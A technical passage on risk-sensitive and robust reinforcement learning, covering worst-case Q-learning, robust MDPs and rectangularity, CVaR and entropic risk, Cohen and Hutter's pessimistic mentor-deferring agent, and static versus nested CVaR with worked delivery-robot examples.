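Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ( (1 − β) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

The formula García and Fernández print lacks the final −Q(s, a). This must be a slip, because without that term the estimated value of an action that always earned 10 points would grow by 10η at every update, without limit. They also state that β = 0 gives standard Q-learning, which is true only if the term is included. Tosatto multiplies the old estimate by 1 − η, which has the same effect, but that version drops γ. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) include the term in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, in a method they call comparable to Gaskett's.

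At β = 0.5, Gaskett's agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it reached the goal in some cases. Klima and colleagues interpret the weight as the probability that an attacker takes control at the next step and chooses the worst available action. This interpretation suggests why the agent had only modest success. With β = 0.5, it learns as if it will lose control at half of its steps, on average, and beside a cliff such an agent would be unlikely to survive for long. Klima and colleagues assume the designer knows or can estimate the weight, and they prove that as it approaches zero, the learned values approach those of ordinary Q-learning.

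Setting β = 1 in Gaskett's algorithm doesn't give Heger's minimax algorithm, although García and Fernández describe the result as the minimax algorithm. Heger's algorithm takes the minimum over the possible random outcomes and assumes that the agent will act well afterwards. Gaskett's takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions and still averages over the random outcomes. For example, the delivery robot has only one action at the door, so the maximum and the minimum are equal and β has no effect. Its estimates settle at 6.92 for the ice and 6 for the gravel, so it takes the ice at every value of β.

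The compromise therefore steers an agent away from places where a wrong move would be disastrous, such as the squares along a cliff, but doesn't necessarily protect it from bad luck. *Balanced Q-learning* (2021), which also mixes an optimistic and a pessimistic target, tested its agent in a cliff world where agents lost 100 points for falling and 1 point for each step, and acted at random 10% of the time. Its agent mostly avoided the squares nearest the edge, while a standard Q-learning agent took the shortest path, along the edge.

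### When every action can end in disaster

Gaskett's cliff is one example of a general fault in the criterion, which ignores how likely the worst outcome is. Suppose the delivery robot can also slip on gravel, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing the same 100 points. Both paths now have a worst case of −100, so the criterion ranks them equally, although the robot slips 10,000 times as often on the ice. If a slip on gravel lost 101 points instead, the criterion would rank the icy path higher, solely because of a loss that almost never happens.

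In real environments, disaster is often possible whatever the agent does. A car can meet a fatal accident on any road, and a robot's motor can fail during any movement. If the reward contains normally distributed noise, there is no lowest return, and Q̂-learning's estimates keep drifting downwards for as long as training lasts. A single false sensor reading can also lower an estimate permanently. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier (2002), calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive" for reasons like these.

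In practice the agent's behaviour would also depend on luck in training, because the algorithm in effect ignores a rare event until it happens and gives it full weight from then on. If 100 robots each crossed the gravel 10,000 times, about one of them would slip. That robot would treat gravel as being as bad as ice, and the other 99 would treat it as perfectly safe.

Heger offered a remedy in a second paper from 1994. The α-value of a policy is the worst return that remains after ignoring the lowest outcomes, whose total probability must be below α. At α = 0.001, the robot would ignore slips on gravel but not on ice, so it would take the gravel, which would have an α-value of 6 against −100 for the ice. At α = 0.05, it would ignore both kinds of slip and take the ice, which would have an α-value of 8 against 6 for the gravel.

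This is in effect value at risk, although García and Fernández list the two under different headings, and it too disregards the size of the losses it ignores. CVaR includes everything in the tail and still distinguishes the paths, giving −100 for the ice and 5.99 for the gravel at α = 0.01. But both measures require the agent to learn how often outcomes occur, so neither is as simple as Heger's update.

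### When the worst case deserves full weight

The case for optimising only the worst outcome is strongest when someone is trying to cause it, because an opponent can change tactics, which makes past frequencies a poor guide. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies an attacker who falsifies what the agent observes, within a fixed limit. The agent keeps a set of states it might really be in and judges each action by the worst of them. The paper rejects averaging over the set because an average "would mix a bad candidate with harmless ones", while the attacker is free to pick the bad one.

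An earlier algorithm, pessimistic Q-learning, uses the minimum both to choose actions during training and to compute the values the agent learns from. The 2026 method uses it only to choose actions and learns from the ordinary greedy target, so a pessimistic estimate at one step does not affect the values of earlier steps.

Maximising the worst possible outcome can also be reasonable without an opponent, when the designers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, and the agent has an acceptable way to avoid the bad ones. The robot with a truly safe gravel path meets both conditions. It scores 0.92 points less on average but never slips, and its designers don't have to estimate how slippery the ice is. Gaskett's agent didn't benefit from caution because it had no safe route.

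The result therefore depends heavily on which possibilities the minimum covers. In the observation attack, the limit on falsification keeps the set of candidate states small, so very unlikely disasters do not dominate the comparison. Designers can also take the minimum over a set of plausible models of the environment and average over chance within each one, as the section "Guarding against a wrong model of the world" explains.

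## Guarding against a wrong model of the world

The ordinary Bellman equation treats the transition probabilities as known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to these estimates, which are often far from accurate. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains all the transition probabilities that the designer considers plausible. The agent then looks for the policy that achieves

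max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[G | π, P]

The inner minimum finds the model under which a policy has its lowest average return. The average within each model still weights outcomes by their probability, so a one-in-a-million accident doesn't dominate the choice of policy the way it does under the worst-case criterion.

### A robust backup, step by step

Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of plausible distributions over the next state when the agent takes action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

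V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

If each set contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. It becomes the worst-case equation if each set contains every distribution over the possible next states, because the minimum puts all the probability on the worst state.

An algorithm solves the equation by repeating a step called a backup, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The delivery robot from the previous section can reach a door by an icy path or a gravel one. The icy path is worth 8 points if the robot stays upright and −100 if it slips, and the gravel path is worth 6. The robot's best estimate of the slip probability is 1%, but its data are compatible with anything from 0 to 3%.

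1. For the ice, the minimum over the interval is at 3%, which gives 0.97 × 8 − 0.03 × 100 = 4.76.
2. For the gravel there is no uncertainty, so the value is 6.
3. The maximum of the two is 6, so the robot takes the gravel.

If the robot used only the best estimate, the ice would be worth 6.92 and the robot would take it. It switches to the gravel when the slip probability on the ice rises above about 1.85%. If the gravel also had a slip probability of up to one in a million, its robust value would be 5.9999, and the robot would still prefer it. When an action has more than two possible next states, taking the minimum means moving as much probability as the intervals allow from better states to worse ones.

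The width of the interval usually comes from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) derives, from a history of observations, a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With at least that confidence, the policy's true average return is no lower than the computed worst case, because the worst case is the lowest average return under any model in the region.

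A robot that has crossed the ice n times without slipping can rule out slip probabilities above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. It needs 161 crossings without a slip before it would choose the ice under the robust backup. But if the map contains 1,000 unknown probabilities, the region has to contain all of them at once with 95% confidence. If the estimates are independent, each interval needs a confidence of about 99.995%, and the robot needs 529 crossings without a slip.

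### Why rectangularity makes the problem manageable

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each action in each state. This is correct only if the probabilities in the uncertainty set can vary independently for each state and action. This assumption is called rectangularity, because the coordinates of points in a rectangle also vary independently. Iyengar (2002) proved in *Robust dynamic programming* that under this assumption, all the main results about solving MDPs by backups carry over to robust MDPs.

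*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), explains why. Once the agent's policy is fixed, an imagined opponent, traditionally called nature, picks the transition probabilities that make the return as low as possible. If nature can pick separately in each state, it faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the permitted distributions, and standard algorithms can solve that MDP. Each round of backups multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, just as in an ordinary MDP.

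The inner minimum often adds little computation. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) gives an algorithm for sets defined by relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its worst-case complexity is the same as that of the ordinary algorithm, which has no inner minimum.

The assumption has a stronger form, sa-rectangularity, and a weaker one, s-rectangularity. Under sa-rectangularity, nature chooses the outcome probabilities separately for each action in each state. Under s-rectangularity, it still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state can be linked. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action at a fork leads to a reward with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. Under sa-rectangularity, both actions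 could fail at once, so no policy could guarantee any reward. Under s-rectangularity, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin gets the reward half the time, whatever p is. The best policy may therefore have to be random under s-rectangularity, while a non-random policy can always be optimal under sa-rectangularity.

If the agent knows that p is exactly 0 or exactly 1, it can do better still by learning. Suppose it returns to the fork every second step, with γ = 0.9. Tossing a coin every time guarantees an average return of 2.37. Tossing it only the first time, and then always taking the action that the first result shows to be right, guarantees 4.29. The robust Bellman equation misses this gain because it covers only policies that depend on the current state. When p can take any value between 0 and 1, learning doesn't raise the guaranteed return, because p could be 0.5,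 in which case the agent learns nothing useful.

### Every estimate wrong in the worst direction

Rectangularity makes an agent cautious because it allows every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at once. Suppose a route crosses ten patches of ice, each with an estimated slip probability of 1% and an uncertainty interval that reaches 3%. The robust agent plans for 3% on every patch, which gives a 26% chance of slipping at least once, compared with 10% under the best estimates. If the errors are independent and each true probability has a 2.5% chance of being 3% or more, the chance that all ten are that high is about one in 10¹⁶.

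If the errors instead have a common cause, such as a faulty friction sensor, planning for all ten together is reasonable. But common causes can also rule out combinations that a rectangular set includes. If cold weather makes the ice slippery and warm weather turns the gravel to mud, the two paths are never at their worst on the same day. A rectangular set still includes the case where both are, so planning with it can make both paths look bad and send the robot on a long detour.

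Removing the assumption makes the problem much harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that even computing the worst case for a fixed policy is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. The best policy may also have to be randomised and depend on the past as well as the current state.

Grand-Clément adapts a short proof of the hardness result. A walker moves at random along one-way roads between n places, starting from the only place that gives a reward. Nature sets the probabilities of each move to keep the walker away from the reward for as long as possible. The probabilities of entering each place must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of leaving it. This rule links the places, so the set of allowed probabilities isn't rectangular. The lowest conceivable return requires the walker to come back exactly every n steps, which is possible only if some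 circuit visits every place once. Finding nature's best choice would therefore show whether the road network has such a circuit, and deciding that is NP-hard.

A small uncertainty set does not help in general either. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with only two candidate models, for non-random policies that depend only on the current state and time. If such policies may randomise, some problems have local optima that are worse than the best policy, so an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard without some assumption about the uncertainty set.

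### Less cautious uncertainty sets

Researchers have looked for less pessimistic sets that are still manageable, for example by limiting the number of errors. In the "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, nature may depart from the best estimates at most k times in an episode. The agent solves this model by adding the number of departures so far to the state. At each step, nature either keeps to the estimate or uses up one departure, whichever gives the lower value. With k = 2, the worst-case chance of slipping on the ten patches is 1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.97² = 13%, half the figure for the rectangular set.

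The number k is hard to justify from data, though, and the agent needs to know how many departures have occurred. A generalisation called k-rectangularity has the same problem. It assumes that the agent sees the probabilities nature picked at each step, but a real agent usually sees only the state it lands in. Grand-Clément calls this an important limitation.

Another idea, r-rectangularity, builds all the transition probabilities from r shared factors and lets each factor vary independently. It can represent links between states, such as when the weather affects every patch of ice. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* notes that neither r-rectangularity nor s-rectangularity is a special case of the other.

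Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) found in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only s-rectangular models are tractable "in all generality", although many others are tractable in a weaker sense. So a designer who wants less caution than s-rectangularity gives has to rely on special structure in the problem.

### Risk aversion as distrust of the probabilities

Robustness to a wrong model and aversion to bad luck look like different goals, but for many risk measures they are mathematically the same. When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure equals the lowest average return over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR the set has a simple description:

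CVaR_α(G) = min over p′ of E_p′[G], where p′(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every outcome ω

An imaginary adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. To lower the average return as much as possible, the adversary starts with the lowest return, multiplies its probability by 1/α, and continues upwards until the probabilities add up to 1. The worst α fraction of outcomes then has all the probability, so the new average is the average over that fraction, which is the definition of CVaR.

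Route A from the earlier comparison returns −100 with probability 1% and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 5, so it can raise the crash probability to 5%. This lowers the average return to 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5, which matches the CVaR calculated earlier.

Entropic risk corresponds to an adversary who can choose any probabilities for the possible outcomes but has to pay for changing them:

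ERM_β(G) = min over p′ of { E_p′[G] + (1/β) KL(p′, p) }

The adversary's penalty depends on the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p′, p) = Σ p′(ω) ln( p′(ω)/p(ω) ). It is zero if the adversary changes nothing and grows as p′ moves away from p. A larger β reduces the penalty for a given change, so the agent becomes more cautious. EVaR replaces the penalty with an upper limit of ln(1/α) on the relative entropy.

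For Route A, the adversaries behave very differently:

| Measure | What the adversary may do | Crash probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Nothing | 1% | 8.9 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | Multiply probabilities by up to 5 | 5% | 4.5 |
| EVaR, α = 0.2 | Change them up to a relative entropy of ln 5 | About 50% | −44.9 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | Change them freely, at 10 points per unit of relative entropy | 99.8% | −54.0 |
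| Worst case | Choose any possible outcome | 100% | −100 |

The table shows why EVaR was so much more cautious than CVaR at the same level. Designers can also use it to check a setting. For example, a designer who considers a 50% crash rate absurd for Route A has a reason to reject EVaR at α = 0.2.

The same connection holds over many steps. *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes* (Osogami, 2012) showed that an MDP with exponential utility is equivalent to a robust MDP with a relative-entropy penalty. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that optimising CVaR protects an agent against the worst modelling errors within a fixed budget for the whole episode. If a disaster requires two independent events that each have a 1% chance, the adversary at α = 0.2 can raise its probability from 0.01% to 0.05%. With a rectangular set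 that allowed a factor of 5 at each step, the adversary could raise it to 0.25%.

### When the real world lies outside the set

If the true probabilities satisfy the adversary's limits, the true average return is at least as high as the risk measure. For Route A at α = 0.2, the average is at least 4.5 as long as the crash probability is no more than 5%. At 10%, the guarantee no longer applies, and the average is −1. The entropic guarantee weakens more gradually. If the true probabilities are p′ and their relative entropy with respect to p is finite, the true average is at least ERM_β(G) − KL(p′, p)/β, though this may be too low to be useful.

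None of these adversaries can make a zero-probability event possible, because multiplying zero by five still gives zero. This is why, in the driving experiment described at the start, CVaR alone didn't keep the agent off the shortcut when its data contained no crashes.

The same margin of safety also can't cover both bad luck and a wrong model. Suppose an engineer chooses α = 0.2 to protect against bad luck, but the true crash probability is 5%. The average return is then 4.5, as guaranteed, but the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is −17.5, because the modelling error has used up the whole margin. To protect against both, the engineer has to apply a risk measure within each model and take the minimum over the models.

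Wang and Chapman give three conditions for using worst-case methods of this kind. The designer must know the limits of the disturbances fairly well, those limits must not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy must not be too cautious to use. They report that these methods have had great success in aerospace, but doubt that disturbances have known limits in every application.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

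Many robust methods assume that the agent already knows the approximate transition probabilities in every state. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that an agent could learn these probabilities only by visiting every state, including the failures it is supposed to avoid. They define an idealised agent that can avoid a new kind of failure even if its designers never described it.

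The agent starts with a countable set of world-models. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history so far, so the world need not be an MDP. Each model has a weight, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. At every step the agent takes the models with the highest weights until together they hold more than a fraction b of the total, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose lowest average return over those models is highest. (The paper writes β for b, which has nothing to do with the β of entropic risk.)

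An agent like this would explore very little by itself, so it can defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. To decide, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It defers if its own pessimistic value is zero, or if the mentor's value in that world exceeds that pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

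1 − (1 − b) / (c × w)

where w is the initial weight of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on E.

The proof uses a "doomsday" model, which agrees with the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence from before E can't distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays at c until then. If b is high enough, the agent's set always includes the doomsday model. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses a different plan or defers to the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E, because the set of models already contains a doomsday model for every event in a broad class.

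The required level of pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a weight of 1% and the doomsday model with a thousandth of that, a 99% guarantee needs b = 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight. If its weight reached 50% and c stayed the same, b = 99.9995% would be enough.

The theorem also applies equally to catastrophes and welcome novelties. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid being the first to cause a reactor leak, but it would also avoid being the first to cure a disease if the cure counted as an event in the class. The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, heads earns 1 point and tails half a point, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

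These results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent's sets contain the true world-model and the mentor's true policy.
- True rewards always stay above some positive minimum.
- A program can recognise the event within time and memory limits tied to those of the world-models.
- For protection against a catastrophe, the mentor must not cause it either.

The first assumption, which older methods also require, is that the uncertainty set contains the true model. Cohen and Hutter make this easier to accept by allowing very large sets, such as one that covers every computable world. But their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

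Such large sets of models also make the agent impossible to run in practice. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when the set is very simple, and they offer it as a guide for approximations. Their approximate algorithm examines every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With 2 actions, 10 observations, 2 reward levels, γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are about 10⁷³⁵ sequences.

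The algorithm also differs from the definition by taking a new minimum at every step, so the worst model can change along the way, much as it can under rectangularity. The definition uses a single worst model for each policy's whole future. The algorithm can therefore be more pessimistic than the agent it is meant to approximate.

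## Measuring risk over the whole episode or at every step

An episode usually has many steps, so a designer who has chosen a risk measure also has to decide when to apply it. Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested risk applies it at every step, to that step's reward plus the value of what follows. If ρ is the chosen measure, such as CVaR at a fixed level, the nested value satisfies

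V(s) = max over a of ρ[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where the next state s′ is the only random quantity in the brackets. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with ρ in place of the average. When ρ is the average, static and nested risk agree, because averaging the averages that follow each next state gives the overall average. For CVaR they can be very far apart.

### A hundred small losses

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, with no discounting and no decisions for the agent to make. At each step the agent loses 1 point with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps, so it loses 10 points on average.

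Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. Episodes with 15 or more losses make up 7.26% of the total and average 16.08 losses. The other 2.74% needed to make up the tenth comes from episodes with exactly 14 losses. The static CVaR is −(0.0726 × 16.08 + 0.0274 × 14) / 0.1, or about −15.5.

Nested CVaR at the same level is calculated backward from the last step. The worst tenth of that step's outcomes are all losses, so the step is worth −1. At the step before, the worst tenth are again all losses, and the future is worth −1 whatever happens, so the value is −2. Continuing back to the start gives −100. Nested CVaR therefore values the episode as if every loss were certain, although the chance of losing all 100 points is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

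An agent using this value would give up 50 points to skip the episode, even though the chance of losing 50 points or more is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. This is over-conservative because, as with rectangular uncertainty sets, the imaginary adversary can apply its full factor of ten at every step instead of once per episode. Chow and colleagues call nested risk "very conservative" for this reason.

A milder risk level (a larger α) reduces the problem, but the right level is hard to choose. In this example nested CVaR equals −10/α for any α from 0.1 to 1, so it matches the static value of −15.5 at α ≈ 0.64. The nested value also depends on what counts as a step. If the agent applied CVaR at 0.1 once every ten steps, to the total of those ten, the value would be −28.5 instead of −100.

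Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than static CVaR, so it isn't a reliable lower bound on the static value. Suppose an agent lands with equal probability in a state that returns 0 for certain or in one that returns −100 with probability 0.3 and 100 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the second state has a CVaR of −20, so the nested value is −20. But the worst half of all episodes consists of every −100 return and some of the 0 returns, which gives a static CVaR of −30.

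### How the best action comes to depend on past luck

Static risk has its own difficulty, which a small game illustrates. The agent first receives 0 or 10 points with equal probability. Either way, it then reaches the same state, where it chooses between a certain 5 points and a gamble that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability. The goal is to maximize static CVaR at α = 0.5.

| After receiving 0 | After receiving 10 | Possible returns | Static CVaR |
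|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 5 | Certain 5 | 5 or 15 | 5 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 10, 12 or 22 | 5 |
| Certain 5 | Gamble | 5 (half the time), 10 or 22 | 5 |
| Gamble | Certain 5 | 0, 12 or 15 (half the time) | 6 |

The best plan is to gamble after a bad start and take the certain 5 points after a good one. Episodes with a good start then return 15, so the worst half of episodes is exactly the half that started with 0. Only the average return of that half matters, and with the gamble it is 6 points.

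A policy that depends only on the current state cannot follow this plan, because the state is the same in both cases. Such a policy gets 5, even if it chooses at random. This is why static CVaR has no Bellman equation on the ordinary state. The equation would give the state a single value and a single best action, regardless of what the agent had already collected. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), on route planning for planetary robots, likewise attributes the dependence on history to applying the measure to the accumulated cost.

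The agent would also want to change the best plan halfway through. Suppose it has just received 0 and recalculates CVaR at 0.5 for the remaining rewards. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes is worth 0 and the safe option is worth 5, so it would now prefer the safe option. An agent that switched in this way in every episode would end up with a CVaR of 5 instead of 6. Ranking the same options differently at an earlier and a later time is called time inconsistency. It arises because the first calculation covers all episodes, while the second covers only those that began badly.

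### The case for nested risk and the case for static risk

Nested risk avoids the conflict because the value of the remaining steps is part of the value at the start. In the game, the certain 5 points is the better choice under nested risk both before and after the first reward. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the general form of such measures as a recursion in which each step has its own one-step risk measure. The recursion also makes nested risk easy to compute, because an algorithm needs only the ordinary state and can work backwards through the steps as it would for an average.

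Static risk gives a number that people can understand. An insurer or a regulator can interpret "the average over the worst tenth of drives" more easily than "the CVaR of the CVaR of the CVaR". Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, argue that static risk better matches how people think about risk in practice. They add that nested risk does not necessarily measure the lower tail of the total return and often produces overly cautious behaviour.

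How much time inconsistency matters depends on who bears the risk. A delivery company with thousands of robots cares about the distribution over all its trips, and it can program each robot to stick to the original plan. But for a patient whose treatment has started badly, the static plan may be hard to defend. Once every possible return lies in the tail, maximizing static CVaR just means maximizing the average return, while the patient might want more caution. And if an episode has gone so well that no possible return lies in the tail, static CVaR is the same for all remaining actions, even if one of them wastes reward.

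The designer may also care about something other than the total, such as the cost of a single period. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to that cost in a system that has settled into a steady state. This suits an operator who wants to avoid very expensive days, but it treats ten bad days in a row the same as ten isolated ones.

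### Bäuerle and Ott's augmented state

In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how to optimise static CVaR exactly with ordinary methods. Their solution rests on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses CVaR as a maximum over a threshold c. The best policy then solves

max over c of max over π of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − G, 0) | π] }

Both operations are maxima, so their order doesn't matter, and an algorithm can find the best policy for each threshold first. In terms of returns, the method works as follows:

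1. Fix a threshold c. The best policy for this threshold is the one with the smallest average shortfall, E[max(c − G, 0)].
2. Add to the state the amount b that the agent still needs to reach the threshold. It starts at c, and after a reward r it becomes (b − r)/γ. Dividing by γ allows for the discounting of later rewards.
3. Replace the rewards. The agent gets nothing until the end of the episode and then a penalty equal to the discounted shortfall. This is an ordinary MDP with an average to maximise, so standard algorithms can solve it.
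4. Compare thresholds, and keep the one with the highest c minus the average shortfall divided by α.

The pair (s, b) is the augmented state. It contains everything about the past that the agent needs, so the best policy no longer depends on the rest of the history. For the game above, the method gives these results:

| Threshold c | After receiving 0 | After receiving 10 | Average shortfall | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.25 |
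|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain 5 | Either | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | Either | Either | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | Gamble | Certain 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 | Gamble | Certain 5 | 4.5 | 6 | −3 |
| 20 | Gamble | Either | 9.5 | 1 | −18 |

At α = 0.5 the best score is 6, which matches the best plan found earlier. At α = 0.25 it is 5, so a more cautious agent takes the certain points after a bad start. The first four columns don't involve α, so one solution of the augmented problem works for every risk level.

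For a fixed policy, the score is concave in the threshold c, but here the policy changes with c, so the score can level off and then rise again. At α = 0.5, it rises to 5, stays flat from c = 5 to c = 10, and then climbs to 6. A search that stopped at the first flat stretch would miss the best plan, so it is safer to try thresholds across the whole range.

One of the construction's two practical drawbacks is that its reward is sparse. Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that every reward before the end is zero, even if the original task gave useful feedback at every step. If an agent finishes 200 steps with a large shortfall, the reward doesn't directly show which step caused it.

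In tasks that go on forever, the problem is worse, because the final penalty never arrives. The Bellman equation becomes

v(s, b) = max over a of γ E[ v(s′, (b − r)/γ) ]

which contains no reward term. A table filled with zeros satisfies it, so an algorithm that starts from zeros, as many do, never changes them. The correct solution grows without limit as b increases, and Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only solution among bounded functions. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee of convergence therefore applies only to a restricted class of starting values, which is hard to enforce with a neural network. (Muni and colleagues propose a version with a reward at every step, which the section "Writing the caution into the reward signal" covers.)

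The other drawback is that b can take any value, so storing it in a table requires rounding it to a grid. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, and a grid with a spacing of 0.1 multiplies the number of states by 2,001. Rounding to the nearest grid point introduces an error of up to 0.05 at each step, and over a long episode these errors could shift the computed CVaR by almost 5. Halving the spacing halves this bound but doubles the size of the table.

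### The shortcut through risk levels

The running total can have a very wide range, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed to put the risk level in the augmented state instead. They built on a result by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, which for a fixed policy splits the CVaR at one step into CVaRs at the next. Leaving out the immediate reward and discounting, it reads

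CVaR_α(G | s) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(G | s′)

The factors ξ(s′) determine how much of the tail comes from each next state. They lie between 0 and 1/α, and their average under P is 1. In the game, the whole tail under the best plan consists of episodes that start with 0, so ξ is 2 after this bad start and 0 after a good one. The risk level after a bad start is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is risk-neutral, so the overall CVaR is the gamble's average of 6.

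Chow and colleagues then let the agent pick the best action separately for each combination of state and risk level. The resulting algorithm handled grids with thousands of states, had error bounds, and appeared to find the best policy for all risk levels at once. Other researchers adopted and extended it, and one group used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

Eight years later, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid of risk levels is. In the paper's counterexample, the risk level is 0.5 and an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between action 1, which returns −50 points with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and action 2, which always returns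 0. In the second state, the agent always receives 10 points.

With action 1, the worst half of episodes consists of the 20% that return −50 and another 30% that return 10. The CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. With action 2, every episode in the worst half returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but Chow and colleagues' recursion gives 4.

The error comes from the order of two operations. Let ζ be the share of the tail that comes from the first state. For each share, the two actions have these values:

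| Share ζ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each action is the lowest value in its column, −14 or 0, so the agent should pick the action whose CVaR is 0. The recursion instead takes the better action for each share and then the lowest of those values, which is 4. In effect, it lets the agent see how the adversary has divided the tail before choosing an action, whereas a real agent has to choose first. Taking the maximum before the minimum can raise the result but never lower it, so any error this causes is an overestimate of the CVaR.

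In that example the recursion can still lead to the right action. Hau and colleagues give a second one in which it does not. The second starting state now returns 200, and the first offers three actions:

| Action | Returns | True CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 with probability 0.75, −600 with probability 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 for certain | 0 |
| 3 | 400 or −100 with equal probability | 50 |

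Action 3 is best, but the recursion never selects it. For the first state alone, action 2 has the highest CVaR at low risk levels and action 1 at high ones, so action 3 is not the best at any level. The recursion takes action 1 or 2 and computes a value of 100, although the true CVaR of both actions is 0. Hau and colleagues show that changing the numbers can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that the failure can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. They suspect earlier researchers missed the problem because the same split is correct for evaluating a fixed policy.

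Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to the risk levels. In the second example, the recursion's policy takes action 2 in the first state if the level there is 0.5 or less, and action 1 if it is higher. The recursion assigns a level of 0.5, so the agent takes action 2 and receives 0. The worst half of episodes then consists of exactly those that began in the first state, so the correct level for that state is 1. But at that level the policy takes action 1. No level fits both the policy's action and the worst half of episodes that results from it, and Godbout and Durand prove that the computed value exceeds the true CVaR exactly when such a conflict is unavoidable.

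Some policies on the same problem cause no conflict, such as the one that takes action 3 at levels of 0.5 or more and action 2 below that. The recursion correctly values this policy at 50, and it is the best policy at α = 0.5. The algorithm does not choose it because another policy has an inflated value of 100.

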